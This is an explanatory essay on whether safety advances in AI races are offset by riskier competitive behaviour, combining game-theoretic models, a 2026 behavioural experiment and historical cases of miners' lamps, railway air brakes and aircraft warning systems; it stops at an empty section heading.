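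An outright increase in risk is harder to get in this model than a complete offset. It requires both an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for how performance determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and considers the result highly unlikely in practice. The jumps in Stafford and colleagues' game are probably large partly because the game offers only a few versions, so a state that wants slightly more performance has to move up to the next version.

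In both models, the effect of an improvement depends on which systems it reaches. In the SPT model, safety insights that don't extend to high-performing systems reduce risk, much as making the cautious version safer can. Improving only the leader's safety can also reduce risk. The formula for winning matters in other race models too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of victory.

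### Do players respond to the level of risk?

Both models assume that players take more risks when the technology becomes safer, but not every race model does. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race. The risk doesn't cancel out in Stafford and colleagues' game, because a state that waits avoids the risk of its own deployment.

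The July 2026 experiment gives some evidence of how people behave. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also earned more right away. Each company earned 1 unit if both chose the safe option and 2 if both chose the unsafe one. If only one chose the unsafe option, it earned 2.4 and its rival earned 0.6.

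The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but it alone risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. They had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found almost no difference. Participants chose unsafely about 56% of the time in both, and the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations. In the 10% group the figure was 64%, about a third of a standard deviation higher. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference, but the group averages are clear.)

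Even that difference is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. When they controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the maximum risk had no significant effect. Appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

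Game theory predicts that participants would behave much more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. In the researchers' simplified, four-strategy version of the game, the equilibria at 10% and 60% involve unsafe play from the first round. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safely and then copy the rival, which keeps both players safe.

The group averages also imply very little risk compensation. A winner who chose unsafely as often as the average participant would have faced a setback risk of about 51% in the 90% group, 33% in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. The risk in the 10% group would have been 5.6% if its participants had chosen unsafely only as often as those in the 60% group. Riskier choices therefore cancelled little of the added safety, whereas in the SPT model competition can cancel all of it.

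The rival's previous choice mattered more. The odds of a player choosing unsafely were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made an unsafe choice as after a safe one. This association may not be causal, since earlier rounds could have influenced both players, but it suggests that one company's caution or recklessness may spread to another even when the danger stays the same.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each extra step a participant was ahead was associated with 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this result was barely statistically significant. After a round in which the participant had chosen unsafely, the estimate was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose unsafely again. These analyses were also not planned in advance. The experiment therefore gives only limited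 support for the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' game.

The setback in the experiment harmed only the player who took the risk, but that alone probably doesn't explain the weak response, since Stafford and colleagues found that their main results also hold for private risks. The size of the stakes may matter more. Participants could lose little more than £2 and had two minutes for each decision, while a government or an AI company could spend months studying how dangerous a system is before deploying it.

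## Firms that divide computing power between safety and performance

In the race that Stafford and colleagues study, each rival chooses how advanced a system to deploy, and the risk follows from that choice. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each firm also buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, so a safety advance can change what firms spend on safety as well as what they build.

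### The formulas

A firm that puts Xp units of computing power into performance and Xs units into safety gets

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s measures safety. B and A are productivity factors, so a firm with twice the A gets twice the safety from the same computing power. The exponents β and α determine how quickly returns diminish. If an exponent is 0.5, a firm must quadruple its computing power to double the result. The technical tradeoff, θ, is the percentage by which s falls when performance rises by 1%.

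Jensen and colleagues chose these formulas because the performance of neural networks tends to grow with computing power in this way. They had much less evidence about safety, only results on some safety benchmarks.

The number s is the odds that a firm causes no disaster, so the probability that it causes none is s/(1 + s). If s is 4, the odds are four to one and the probability is 80%. In the main version of the model, each firm can cause a disaster independently, so if two firms each have an 80% chance of causing none, the chance of no disaster is 64%. In another version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

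The prize is worth 1, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A firm with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. A disaster cancels the prize and costs each firm d. If σ is the chance of no disaster, q is the firm's chance of winning and r is the price of computing power, the firm maximises

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

### Where the three kinds of progress enter

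Making safety cheaper increases A. If A doubles and α is 0.5, a firm can keep the same safety and performance while using a quarter as much computing power for safety.

The model as it stands cannot represent an effectiveness gain. At any fixed performance, s grows without limit as a firm adds computing power, so the firm can bring the probability of no disaster as close to 1 as it is willing to pay for. Representing an effectiveness gain would require adding a ceiling m, so that each firm's probability becomes m·s/(1 + s), and then raising m.

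Performance-enhancing safety is harder to fit into the model. Jensen and colleagues represent a market that rewards safety, such as the one for self-driving cars, with a low or negative θ. This suits a carmaker whose better perception software also prevents crashes, but it works less well where customers pay more for a good crash record, because extra safety doesn't raise a firm's chance of winning in the formulas. Modeling such a market requires a contest that scores firms on safety as well as performance.

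A technique can also raise A and B together. Whether it then makes the race safer depends on θ, as the derivation below shows.

### When dearer computing power makes AI safer

Substituting the formula for p into the one for s gives

s = A·B^(−θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ)

If a firm multiplies both inputs by c, it multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and the firm quadruples its computing power for each purpose, performance doubles and the effect on safety depends on θ.

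| θ | s is multiplied by | Chance of no disaster, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 85% |
| −0.5 | 2.83 | 92% |

The paper's Claim 1 is that, when firms are identical, a higher price of computing power raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Cheaper computing power lets firms buy more for both safety and performance. If θ exceeds α/β, the extra performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety work increases it.

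The intuition assumes that firms keep the same split between safety and performance, which they need not do. Jensen and colleagues let the split vary, but they checked the claim numerically at many settings instead of proving it. A short derivation, which is not in their paper, proves it for two identical firms with independent risks. Each firm buys computing power until another unit costs as much as it brings in. In equilibrium, this makes spending on safety and on performance

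r·Xs = α(½ + d)·s²/(1 + s)³

r·Xp = β·(s/(1 + s))²·[¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + s)]

Apart from fixed parameters, both amounts depend only on s. Call them F(s) and G(s). Putting them into the formula for s and moving every term that contains s to the left gives

s·F(s)^(−α)·G(s)^(θβ) = A·B^(−θ)·r^(θβ − α)

When θ is not negative and α is at most 0.5, the left side rises with s, so anything that increases the right side makes both firms safer. A higher price r increases the right side exactly when θβ is greater than α, which is Claim 1.

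Nobody has good measurements of θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues, that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly with size, as a case where cheaper inputs might improve safety. This is weak evidence about more dangerous systems. In a summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen doubts that changing prices alone is a promising policy and suggests that a discount for firms that pass a safety audit would probably work better.

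Market size may matter as much as the technology. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide resources, in this case between safety and speed towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). More resources per firm always bring the expected arrival date forward, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

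### What cheaper safety does

Jensen and colleagues mainly vary the price of computing power and what firms believe about A. They also change A itself when comparing some subsidies, but they don't report what a higher A alone does to the risk, so the paper doesn't directly test a cost reduction. We can infer from the equation above that, under the same conditions, a higher A makes the race safer whatever the value of θ, because A is on the right side with no exponent. When α and β are both 0.5, doubling A changes the chance of disaster as much as cutting the price of computing power to a sixteenth if θ is 0.5, or raising that price sixteenfold if θ is 1.5.

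The next table shows the model's solutions for two firms, with α = β = θ = 0.5, B = r = d = 1 and A = 10 unless otherwise stated. The ceiling and the market reward are additions to the model.

| Change | Spending on safety | Performance | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reduction: A rises from 10 to 20 | −26% | +18% | 73% to 82% |
| Effectiveness gain: the ceiling rises from 0.90 to 0.95 | +10% | +6% | 59% to 66% |
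| Market reward: the contest scores p·s^0.2 instead of p | +18% | −4% | 73% to 75% |

After the cost reduction, the firms choose more performance, so safety and performance are complements here. If the firms had kept their old spending, the chance of no disaster would have reached 85%, so the change in their spending removes a little over a quarter of the safety gain.

Competition doesn't remove all of the safety gain because extra performance costs money. If only computing power for safety cost money, each firm would add performance until s was 4θ(½ + d) − 1, which is 2 in this example. This expression does not depend on A, so better safety techniques would not improve safety. The same complete offset appeared in the earlier contest example, where performance was free, and in the SPT model of Modeling Cooperation below the performance boundary. How much of the safety gain from a cost reduction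 survives competition therefore depends heavily on the cost of extra performance.

The higher ceiling makes each unit of computing power more likely to bring a return, so the firms spend more on both safety and performance, as they do when computing power gets cheaper. The example understates one danger because firms in this model can't leave the race. A higher ceiling could tempt a cautious lone developer into deploying, but it can't have that effect on these firms.

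A technique that raises both productivity factors, A and B, makes the race safer exactly when it increases A·B^(−θ). If it doubles B, A must rise by more than 41% when θ is 0.5 and must nearly triple when θ is 1.5. When θ is zero or negative, any increase in A is enough.

A negative θ can also make safety and performance substitutes. Firms then buy performance partly for the safety it brings, and need less of it when safety becomes cheaper. With θ at −1.5 and the other settings unchanged, there is an equilibrium in which doubling A from 125 to 250 lowers performance by 5% and safety spending by 29%, while the chance of no disaster rises from 81% to 87%. A technique that raised A by 41% and B by 26% would have the same effect on safety and spending, but would raise performance by 20%. Rivalry can also make safety and performance substitutes. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, faster safety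 progress favours restraint, and firms that switch from racing to restraint develop more slowly.

### Beliefs and budgets

Firms' beliefs about A matter because firms act on them before knowing whether they are true. If both firms in the first example believed that A had doubled to 20 when it was still 10, they would cut safety spending and add performance as before, and the chance of no disaster would fall from 73% to 68%.

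Jensen and colleagues use such beliefs to study subsidies. They call a firm safety-conscious if it thinks A is low, meaning that safety is expensive. In the version where only the winner can cause a disaster, they find that subsidising the safety-conscious firm is better than subsidising its rival if the rival is confident enough that safety is cheap. If the two firms' beliefs are closer, it can be better to subsidise the confident firm, because it may cut corners to catch up if it falls behind. The result does not hold when each firm's risk is independent. A subsidy large enough to put one firm too far ahead to catch makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, but only if the prize is fixed, because a firm that valued performance for its own sake would keep trying to increase it.

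Cheaper safety can shrink safety budgets, so a regulator might want to fix the share of computing power that goes to safety. Gan tests this in a model where labs divide computing power among customers, capability research and safety. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk of catastrophe in the race from 75% to 54%, while a common rule on capability research lowers it to 4%. Diminishing returns explain part of the difference. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising the share fivefold speeds up learning by only about 60%.

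### Predictions for each kind of progress

The table below combines these results with those for a lone developer and for two states. "Proved" means a result follows mathematically from the assumptions of at least one of the models. "Illustrated" means it holds in a worked example, and "conjectured" means it extends the reasoning to a case nobody has worked out. No entry is an observation about real companies.

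The models differ mainly on the effect of cost reductions when safety and performance are complements. These reductions can raise the total risk in both *Notes on risk compensation* and the two-state race, but developers in those two models don't pay for extra performance, whereas firms that must buy computing power for it do.

| Kind of progress | Safety and performance are | Safety spending | Performance chosen | Total risk |
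|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reduction | Substitutes | Falls (illustrated) | Falls (illustrated) | Falls (illustrated) |
| Cost reduction | Complements | Falls once each firm's safety level is above two thirds (proved) | Rises (proved) | Falls if performance is costly enough (proved); can rise if it is free (proved) |
| Effectiveness gain | Substitutes | Rises slightly (conjectured) | Rises slightly (conjectured) | Falls if firms already deploy (conjectured) |
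| Effectiveness gain | Complements | Rises slightly (illustrated) | Rises slightly, or stays the same for a lone developer that already deploys (illustrated) | Falls if firms already deploy; can rise if the low ceiling had kept them from deploying (illustrated) |
| Performance-enhancing safety | Substitutes | Falls (illustrated) | Rises if the technique also raises B (illustrated) | Falls (illustrated) |
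| Performance-enhancing safety | Complements | Rises if buyers pay for safety itself (illustrated) | Falls if buyers pay for safety itself; rises if they pay for capability (illustrated) | Falls if buyers pay for safety itself (illustrated); if the technique raises B, falls only if A rises by a larger factor than B^θ (proved) |

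## Miners' lamps and railway brakes

Two nineteenth-century devices, the miners' safety lamp and the automatic railway brake, allow a first comparison of these predictions with what people did. Both made dangerous work safer and let their users produce more.

### A flame inside gauze

Coal seams give off firedamp, a gas that is mostly methane and explodes if it mixes with air and meets a flame. On 25 May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. The local rector, John Hodgson, published an account of it against the coal owners' wishes. Reformers then founded a society to prevent mine accidents, and in 1815 it asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help.

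The historian Frank James explains in *Safety Underground* (2015) that Davy wanted a lamp that let out light but not enough heat to ignite firedamp in the surrounding air. He enclosed the flame in a cylinder of fine wire gauze. Firedamp can enter through the holes and burn inside, but the metal absorbs so much heat that the gas outside does not catch fire. The flame also grows taller and bluer in firedamp, which warns the miner.

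The gauze works only in fairly still air. In 1822 Goldsworthy Gurney found that flame passed through it in an explosive mixture moving at five feet a second, according to Robert Galloway's *Annals of Coal Mining*. The mining engineer John Buddle ventilated his collieries with a current of about three feet a second, and a miner walking into that current would raise the speed of the air past his lamp to roughly seven. Davy had demonstrated the danger himself in 1816 and told users to shield the lamp in strong currents. Seventy years later, the MP Thomas Burt asked ministers about collieries that still used the lamp, citing a Royal Commission's finding, recorded in Hansard, that it was "utterly unsafe" in currents above six feet a second.

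### Lamps for some miners, candles for others

Davy took out no patent, and the lamp cost only five or six shillings, according to Buddle's 1829 testimony to the House of Lords (*Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*). Miners first tested it underground in January 1816, and within about a year hundreds around Newcastle were carrying one. The lamp replaced the steel mill, a hand-turned wheel that struck sparks from a flint to give a weak light. The mill was so tiring to turn that two people had to alternate, and its sparks could ignite gas. At Hebburn in 1825, four men died after someone used a steel mill while the safety lamps were cooling.

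However, the lamp gave about a quarter as much light as a candle, and some owners had to pay miners extra to use it. In 1866 The Engineer argued that dim light was itself dangerous, because falling rock caused most mining accidents.

Gunpowder was a bigger obstacle. Northern miners worked a seam in two stages, first cutting passages through the coal and leaving pillars to hold up the roof, then removing the pillars. They used safety lamps in the second stage, but in the first they blasted the coal loose, and most managers saw little point in protecting a flame when the blast could ignite the gas anyway. Buddle and another leading engineer, Nicholas Wood, both said that some coal could not be mined profitably without blasting. Twenty years after Davy's invention, only a few collieries used safety lamps throughout. In the Midlands, many mines used them only to check for gas.

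### Did the lamp open gassier seams?

Buddle told the Lords that explosions had killed about as many people since the lamp's introduction as before. He believed that the lamp had prevented accidents, but that owners were now working mines "which we could not have possibly worked without it". A parliamentary committee found in 1835 that more people had died in the 18 years after the lamp's introduction than in the 18 years before.

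The history of individual collieries supports Buddle. The owners of Walker Colliery abandoned it in 1811, after taking all the coal they could reach with candles and steel mills, and reopened it with Davy lamps in 1817. Other owners went back for pillars of coal they had left behind. The explosions that *Annals of Coal Mining* lists in Northumberland and Durham between July 1817 and the end of 1835 killed about 600 people. Four of the explosions, at Wallsend and Jarrow, killed 230 of these people. All four were in the deep and gassy Bensham seam, which neither colliery had reached before 1820.

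But owners were digging deeper before they had the lamp. Felling colliery had begun work on a lower seam a year before its 1812 disaster, and the Pitt Rivers Museum attributes the late eighteenth-century rise in explosions to deeper mining. Owners might therefore have mined some of the Bensham seam without Davy's lamp. Miners also did not use the lamp everywhere in that seam. Candles ignited the gas at Jarrow in 1830, and a naked light probably did so at Wallsend in 1835, in explosions that killed 144 people in total.

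James gives a more favourable statistic. In the north-eastern coalfield, deaths per million tons of coal rose steeply before 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards and then declined gradually, apart from a jump in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell killed 95. This is compatible with Buddle's evidence, because if deaths per ton halve while output doubles, the total number of deaths stays the same.

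Comparisons of total deaths are also weak because the early figures may be too low. Before Felling, newspaper editors avoided reporting explosions for fear of giving offence. Upton and Roberts, two of the Davy lamp's most determined critics in 1835, argued that the lamp itself caused explosions, but they were also selling a patented rival.

Another explanation is that owners relied on lamps and neglected ventilation. A committee formed at South Shields after an explosion in 1839 reached this conclusion, according to a review in The Spectator, *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines* (1843). To avoid the expense of extra shafts, one colliery ventilated at least 70 miles of passages through a single pit less than 14 feet across. Because lamps displaced ventilation, another safety measure, this is closer to crowding out than to risk compensation. Reopening an abandoned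 seam is risk compensation in the sense of Trammell's model.

Owners had some reason to prevent explosions. Buddle said sinking a pit could cost more than £30,000 and that nobody would insure it. But much of the harm was an externality, because the lives lost cost the owners much less. When an inquest jury called the Haswell explosion an accident, the owners did not have to compensate the victims' families.

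Which kinds of progress the lamp represents depends on what it replaced. Compared with the steel mill, it was cheaper because it saved labour, and more effective because it was safer than any other light bright enough to work by in firedamp. Where miners would otherwise have left the coal in the ground, it also enhanced performance. Where they could use candles, the lamp reduced performance, and they often did without it. The reopened collieries fit the prediction that a higher safety ceiling can increase total risk if the old ceiling had kept people out. However, the total number of deaths does not prove that this happened, because gunpowder, poor ventilation and deeper mining also changed the danger.

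Total deaths eventually stopped keeping pace with output. Murray and Silvestre report in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* that European coal output grew about sevenfold over that half-century, while the risk of a fatal accident fell by 50 to 75% in every major producer they studied except Prussia. They attribute much of this fall to better lamps and ventilation. The two had to improve together, because mechanical fans created air currents that the first lamps could not withstand. Belgium required a lamp that tolerated a slight breeze in 1851, but Davy's design still made up 60% of safety lamps in Britain in 1868.

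### A brake that air pressure holds off

Before power brakes, crews stopped a train by turning handwheels on individual cars. On American freight trains, brakemen ran along the roofs of the moving cars in all weather to do this. George Westinghouse's first air brake, introduced in 1869, let the driver send compressed air down a pipe to press the brakes against the wheels. If the pipe broke, the brakes stopped working.

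His automatic brake, which followed a few years later, solved this by giving each car its own supply of air. A pump on the locomotive fills a pipe running the length of the train, and the pipe fills a reservoir under every car, as Buffalo History Gazette (2010) describes. While the pressure in the pipe stays high, a valve on each car keeps the brakes off. To stop, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The fall in pressure makes the valve release air from the car's reservoir into a cylinder, which pushes the brakes on. Restoring the pressure releases the brakes and refills the reservoir.

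A burst hose or a broken coupling also empties the pipe, so the train stops without anyone having to act. Some other failures are still dangerous. Repeated braking can drain the reservoirs faster than the pump refills them, and a closed valve between two cars leaves the driver unable to control the brakes behind the valve.

### Faster stops and longer trains

In trials on Britain's North Eastern Railway in 1877, trains travelling at 50 miles an hour took an average of 15 seconds and 650 feet to stop, according to *The Perfect Train-Brake*. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a brake that halves the distance lets a train run about 40% faster and still stop in the same distance as before. A railway can use the better brake for more safety, more speed or some of each.

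Freight trains were harder to stop because they were longer. The fall in pressure started at the locomotive and took several seconds to reach the back. At 20 miles an hour a train covers 29 feet every second, so the rear cars ran hard into the front ones, which were already braking.

In 1886 and 1887 the Master Car Builders' Association, an American trade body, tested rival brakes on 50-car freight trains at Burlington, Iowa. The competitors' engineers most dreaded the test on a downhill run of about two miles. *The Burlington Brake Trials* describes the train entering it at 20 miles an hour, with half its cars loaded and half empty. In another test, the organisers split a moving train to check that both halves would brake by themselves. The front half could stop first, and during one test of the Eames vacuum brake the rear half hit it, damaging two cars. In later tests the driver held the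 front brakes off until the danger had passed.

The most impressive stops at Burlington came from air brakes with electric valves, which could brake the whole train at once. Later in 1887 Westinghouse got a similar result without electricity. His quick-action valve let air out of the pipe at each car, so each car quickly passed the signal to the next. Trains of 50 cars could then make emergency stops without the violent shocks, and railways adopted the design as their standard.

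### Passenger trains and the Armagh accident

American railways put air brakes on passenger trains without waiting for a law. By the early 1870s the Union Pacific required them on every car of its passenger trains, according to notes published by Stanford University. A railway usually ran its passenger trains with its own cars, so it got most of the benefit, including faster schedules and fewer accidents to passengers.

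In Britain, adoption was slower and companies used different brakes. In August 1877 the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railway safety, sent railway companies a circular pressing them to agree on a good continuous brake, one that works along the whole train. The Board wanted a brake that would apply itself if something failed, but had no power to require one.

On 12 June 1889 an excursion train full of Sunday-school children stalled on a steep hill near Armagh, in Ireland. Its continuous vacuum brake was not automatic, so it worked only on carriages connected to the locomotive. The crew decided to take the front carriages ahead and come back for the rest. Once they uncoupled the train, only a handbrake and some stones under the wheels held the rear carriages. The front part rolled back slightly and knocked the rear carriages loose. They ran down the hill into the next train,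 and about 80 people died.

Within three months Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act 1889. It gave the Board of Trade power to require passenger trains to have continuous brakes that applied automatically if the connection along the train failed. The Act also covered signalling that kept trains a safe distance apart and equipment that prevented signals from conflicting with the position of the points. In 1901 no passenger died in a train accident in the United Kingdom, but this can't all be credited to the brakes, because the Act introduced the three measures together.

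### American freight and the Act of 1893

The first experimental freight train with air brakes passed through Nebraska in May 1884, hauling 23 cars from Chicago to Denver, according to a newspaper report reproduced by History Nebraska. In 1887 the Bee Line railway built 25 freight cars with the brake, according to ExplorePAHistory's *The Bee Line Equips Its First Train with Westinghouse Air Brakes, 1887*. By 1891 the Northern Pacific, which crossed the Rockies and the Cascades, had fitted the brake to 75 to 80% of its freight cars. Companies running fast freight also bought it. But most freight cars nationally had only handbrakes when Congress acted in 1893.

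Freight cars travelled widely over other companies' lines, so a railway that fitted its cars with air brakes paid the whole cost while other railways received much of the benefit. Its own trains also included many cars from other owners, and one car without an air pipe cut off the air supply to every car behind it.

As an illustration, if a railway assembles 30 cars in random order and 80% have the brake while the rest have no pipe, the driver controls the brakes only on the cars ahead of the first one without a pipe, about four on average. If 95% have the brake, the average rises to about 15. Moving the equipped cars to the front would give the driver 24 working brakes in the first case, but sorting cars takes time and labour. The value of each new brake therefore depended on how many other owners had bought one.

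The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required every interstate train, from 1898, to have enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control its speed without help from brakemen. A railway that met this standard could refuse cars from connecting lines if their brakes did not work with its own. The Act also required couplers that joined automatically, so that workers no longer had to step between moving cars. Regulators later extended the deadline to 1900, and in 1903 Congress set a minimum share of each train's cars that had to have their brakes in use.

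Britain is a useful comparison because its 1889 Act left out goods trains. British goods wagons moved between companies, as American ones did, and many belonged to collieries and merchants. Large numbers still had no continuous brake in the mid-twentieth century. British journeys were shorter and wagons smaller, so owners also had less private reason to fit one, but the contrast suggests that the American law affected more than when railways adopted the brake.

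### Deaths among railway workers

The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, recorded 2,727 deaths among American railway employees in the year to June 1893 and 3,632 in the year to June 1904. Freight traffic rose faster, from about 94 billion to 175 billion ton-miles, so deaths per ton-mile fell by nearly 30%. The annual death rate among trainmen, whom the new equipment was most meant to protect, went from about one in 115 to one in 120.

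That small change is the net result of larger changes in both directions. Injuries from coupling cars fell by more than half, mainly because of the new couplers. By 1904 the average freight train carried about two thirds more, thanks to bigger locomotives and cars as well as better brakes. Heavier trains on busier lines created other dangers. The trainmen's death rate was lower during the depression of the mid-1890s and rose again as traffic recovered, so the comparison also depends on the years chosen. Nobody can separate the brake's effect from the other causes using these totals alone.

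The automatic brake was an effectiveness gain, because no number of brakemen could stop a train that had broken apart as reliably. It was also performance-enhancing, since it permitted faster and longer trains. Railways used it to carry more, as the models predict when safety and performance are complements. Unlike a colliery, which kept the extra coal its lamps made possible, a railway that bought freight brakes gave part of the benefit to its competitors. A technique can therefore improve performance across an industry and still be a poor purchase for the first company to adopt it.

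## Aircraft instruments and cockpit warning systems

An airline that learned to fly through cloud could take off on nights when its rivals had to cancel, so it kept most of the benefit, unlike a railway that bought freight brakes. Airlines have also bought safety equipment that earns them almost nothing in ordinary service, such as alarms that warn a crew of high ground or another aircraft. Comparing these alarms with the instruments used to fly through cloud is one way to test whether performance-enhancing safety spreads faster, and with less compulsion, than safety that only prevents crashes.

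### Losing control in cloud

People sense rotation partly through fluid-filled canals in the inner ear. When an aircraft starts to turn, the fluid lags behind the canal and bends tiny hairs, which creates the feeling of turning. After about 20 seconds of steady turning, the fluid has caught up, the hairs straighten and the pilot feels level. If the pilot then levels the wings, the fluid keeps moving. This feels like a turn in the opposite direction, so the pilot may bank back into the original turn.

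In clear air, a pilot can correct the mistake by glancing at the horizon. In cloud, the bank can steepen into what pilots call a graveyard spiral, in which the aircraft dives and pulling back on the controls to stop the dive only tightens the turn.

*180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954) measured how quickly pilots with no instrument training get into danger when they can't see outside. The researchers took up 20 such pilots and blocked their view with coloured goggles and windows. They also covered the artificial horizon, which shows whether an aircraft is tilted, and the directional gyroscope, which shows its heading. All 20 pilots got into a dangerous position, 19 of them in a spiral, after an average of 178 seconds and in as little as 20.

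After about two hours of practice with the simpler instruments that remained, the same pilots turned round and descended safely in 59 of 60 trials, so training mattered as well as equipment. Other pilots objected that the course might cause risk compensation by tempting people to fly on through cloud instead of escaping from it. In response, the researchers added an exercise that trainees were bound to fail, which was to find a particular place without seeing the ground.

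In the 1920s, aircraft instruments were so imprecise that instructors told students to trust their senses, as the historian Richard Hallion recounts for HistoryNet. In one year the US Post Office's pilots made nearly 800 forced landings because of fog and cloud, about one for every 20 hours in the air.

### What Doolittle demonstrated

In 1928 a fund set up by the Guggenheim family began working on the problem of flying in fog. It opened a laboratory at Mitchel Field on Long Island, and the Army lent it James Doolittle, a test pilot with a doctorate in aeronautical engineering. *First Blind Flight*, IEEE's history of the project, describes the equipment that he and his colleagues brought together.

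| Aid | How it worked | What the pilot could read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial horizon | A spinning gyroscope kept a bar level behind a small aeroplane symbol | Whether the aircraft was banking, climbing or diving |
| Directional gyroscope | A gyroscope held a compass card steady after the pilot had set it | Heading, without the lag of a magnetic compass |
| Sensitive altimeter | Fine gears drove one hand through a full turn every 1,000 feet | Changes in height of 20 feet or less |
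| Radio beacons | Two signals matched only along the correct course, and a marker beacon showed the edge of the airfield | Whether the aircraft was left or right of its course, and when it reached the field |

On the morning of 24 September 1929, Doolittle took off alone in thick fog, circled and landed about ten minutes later. The official flight followed as the fog lifted. This time a hood covered his cockpit, and a second pilot, Benjamin Kelsey, held his hands in the air to show that he was not flying the plane. In a 15-minute flight, Doolittle took off, flew a set course and landed without seeing outside.

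The flight showed that the combination could work for an expert who had practised more than a hundred times, but not that airlines could land this way. Doolittle told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Blind* (1989) that he flew a shallow glide into the ground at 60 miles an hour and let the landing gear absorb the shock. For decades afterwards, airline crews normally used instruments to fly through cloud and then landed by sight. It also isn't certain that all the equipment was on board. Hallion and the gyroscope's maker both reported that Doolittle had the directional gyroscope, but IEEE points out that it is missing from a newspaper's labelled photograph of the instrument panel.

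### Safer flights and more of them

In July 1929 Transcontinental Air Transport began taking passengers across the United States in 48 hours, flying them by day and putting them on trains at night. By 1934 its successor, TWA, was flying the route overnight in about 18 hours. Faster aircraft and lighted airways partly explain the change, but an airline could hardly have sold tickets for nightly transcontinental flights if pilots had been forced to land whenever they met cloud.

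According to federal statistics, American domestic airlines flew about 85 million passenger-miles in 1930 and about 1.15 billion in 1940, while passenger deaths fell from roughly 28 to 3 per 100 million passenger-miles. Annual deaths still rose from 24 to 35 because traffic grew more than thirteenfold and the risk per mile fell only about ninefold. Annual deaths varied widely, from 44 in 1936 to nine in 1939, so the increase between 1930 and 1940 means little by itself. But the large improvement in safety per mile clearly did not bring a similar fall in total deaths.

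Risk per use is the chance of a crash on a single flight, and total risk is the chance of a crash across all flights. If n flights each carry an independent risk p, the expected number of crashes is np and the chance of having none is (1 − p)ⁿ. An airline that makes ten flights a year, each with a 1% risk, has a 90% chance of a year without a crash. If better equipment cuts the risk to 0.1% per flight but the airline then makes 200 flights a year, that chance drops to 82%.

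A passenger deciding whether to board cares about the risk per flight. Total risk matters more for people who don't choose the activity and for disasters that would be unacceptable even once. A higher total doesn't mean the instruments do more harm than good, since the extra passengers wanted to travel and some would otherwise have travelled in more dangerous ways.

Flying in cloud also made one kind of accident more likely. A crew with good instruments could keep an aircraft under control and still fly it into a mountain they hadn't seen, which engineers call controlled flight into terrain. Several of the airliners lost in 1936 hit mountains in bad weather, and this kind of accident remained one of the main causes of airline deaths for decades.

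### Warnings of high ground

Don Bateman, an engineer at the American equipment maker Sundstrand, began work on a ground-proximity warning system in the 1960s. It used a radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground to measure the aircraft's height above it. A computer calculated how fast the gap was closing and sounded an alarm if the aircraft was descending too steeply or the ground was rising too quickly.

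On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in cloud, killing all 92 people on board. The aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system, according to AOPA, an association of private pilots. Its ordinary radio altimeter sounded a horn only seconds before the crash. Later that month, America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to fit Bateman's type of system.

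The early system sensed only the ground below, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. It also gave many false alarms, and a crew that has heard several may not react to a real one. In November 1983 the captain of an Avianca Boeing 747 approaching Madrid acknowledged the warning but didn't climb, and 181 people died. An enhanced version introduced in 1996 can warn crews earlier because it compares the aircraft's satellite position with a digital map of the terrain (NBAA, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*).

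Scheduled airlines had about 1.5 crashes into terrain per million departures when Bateman began and 0.15 in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman*. Many of the later crashes were in regions that did not require the equipment. The rate fell tenfold, while airline departures worldwide grew only about three and a half times between 1970 and 2015. Even allowing for growth in the late 1960s, the number of these crashes must have fallen too.

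Besides the alarm, Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* credits electronic displays and better navigation, which help a crew avoid situations that would set off the alarm.

### Warnings of other aircraft

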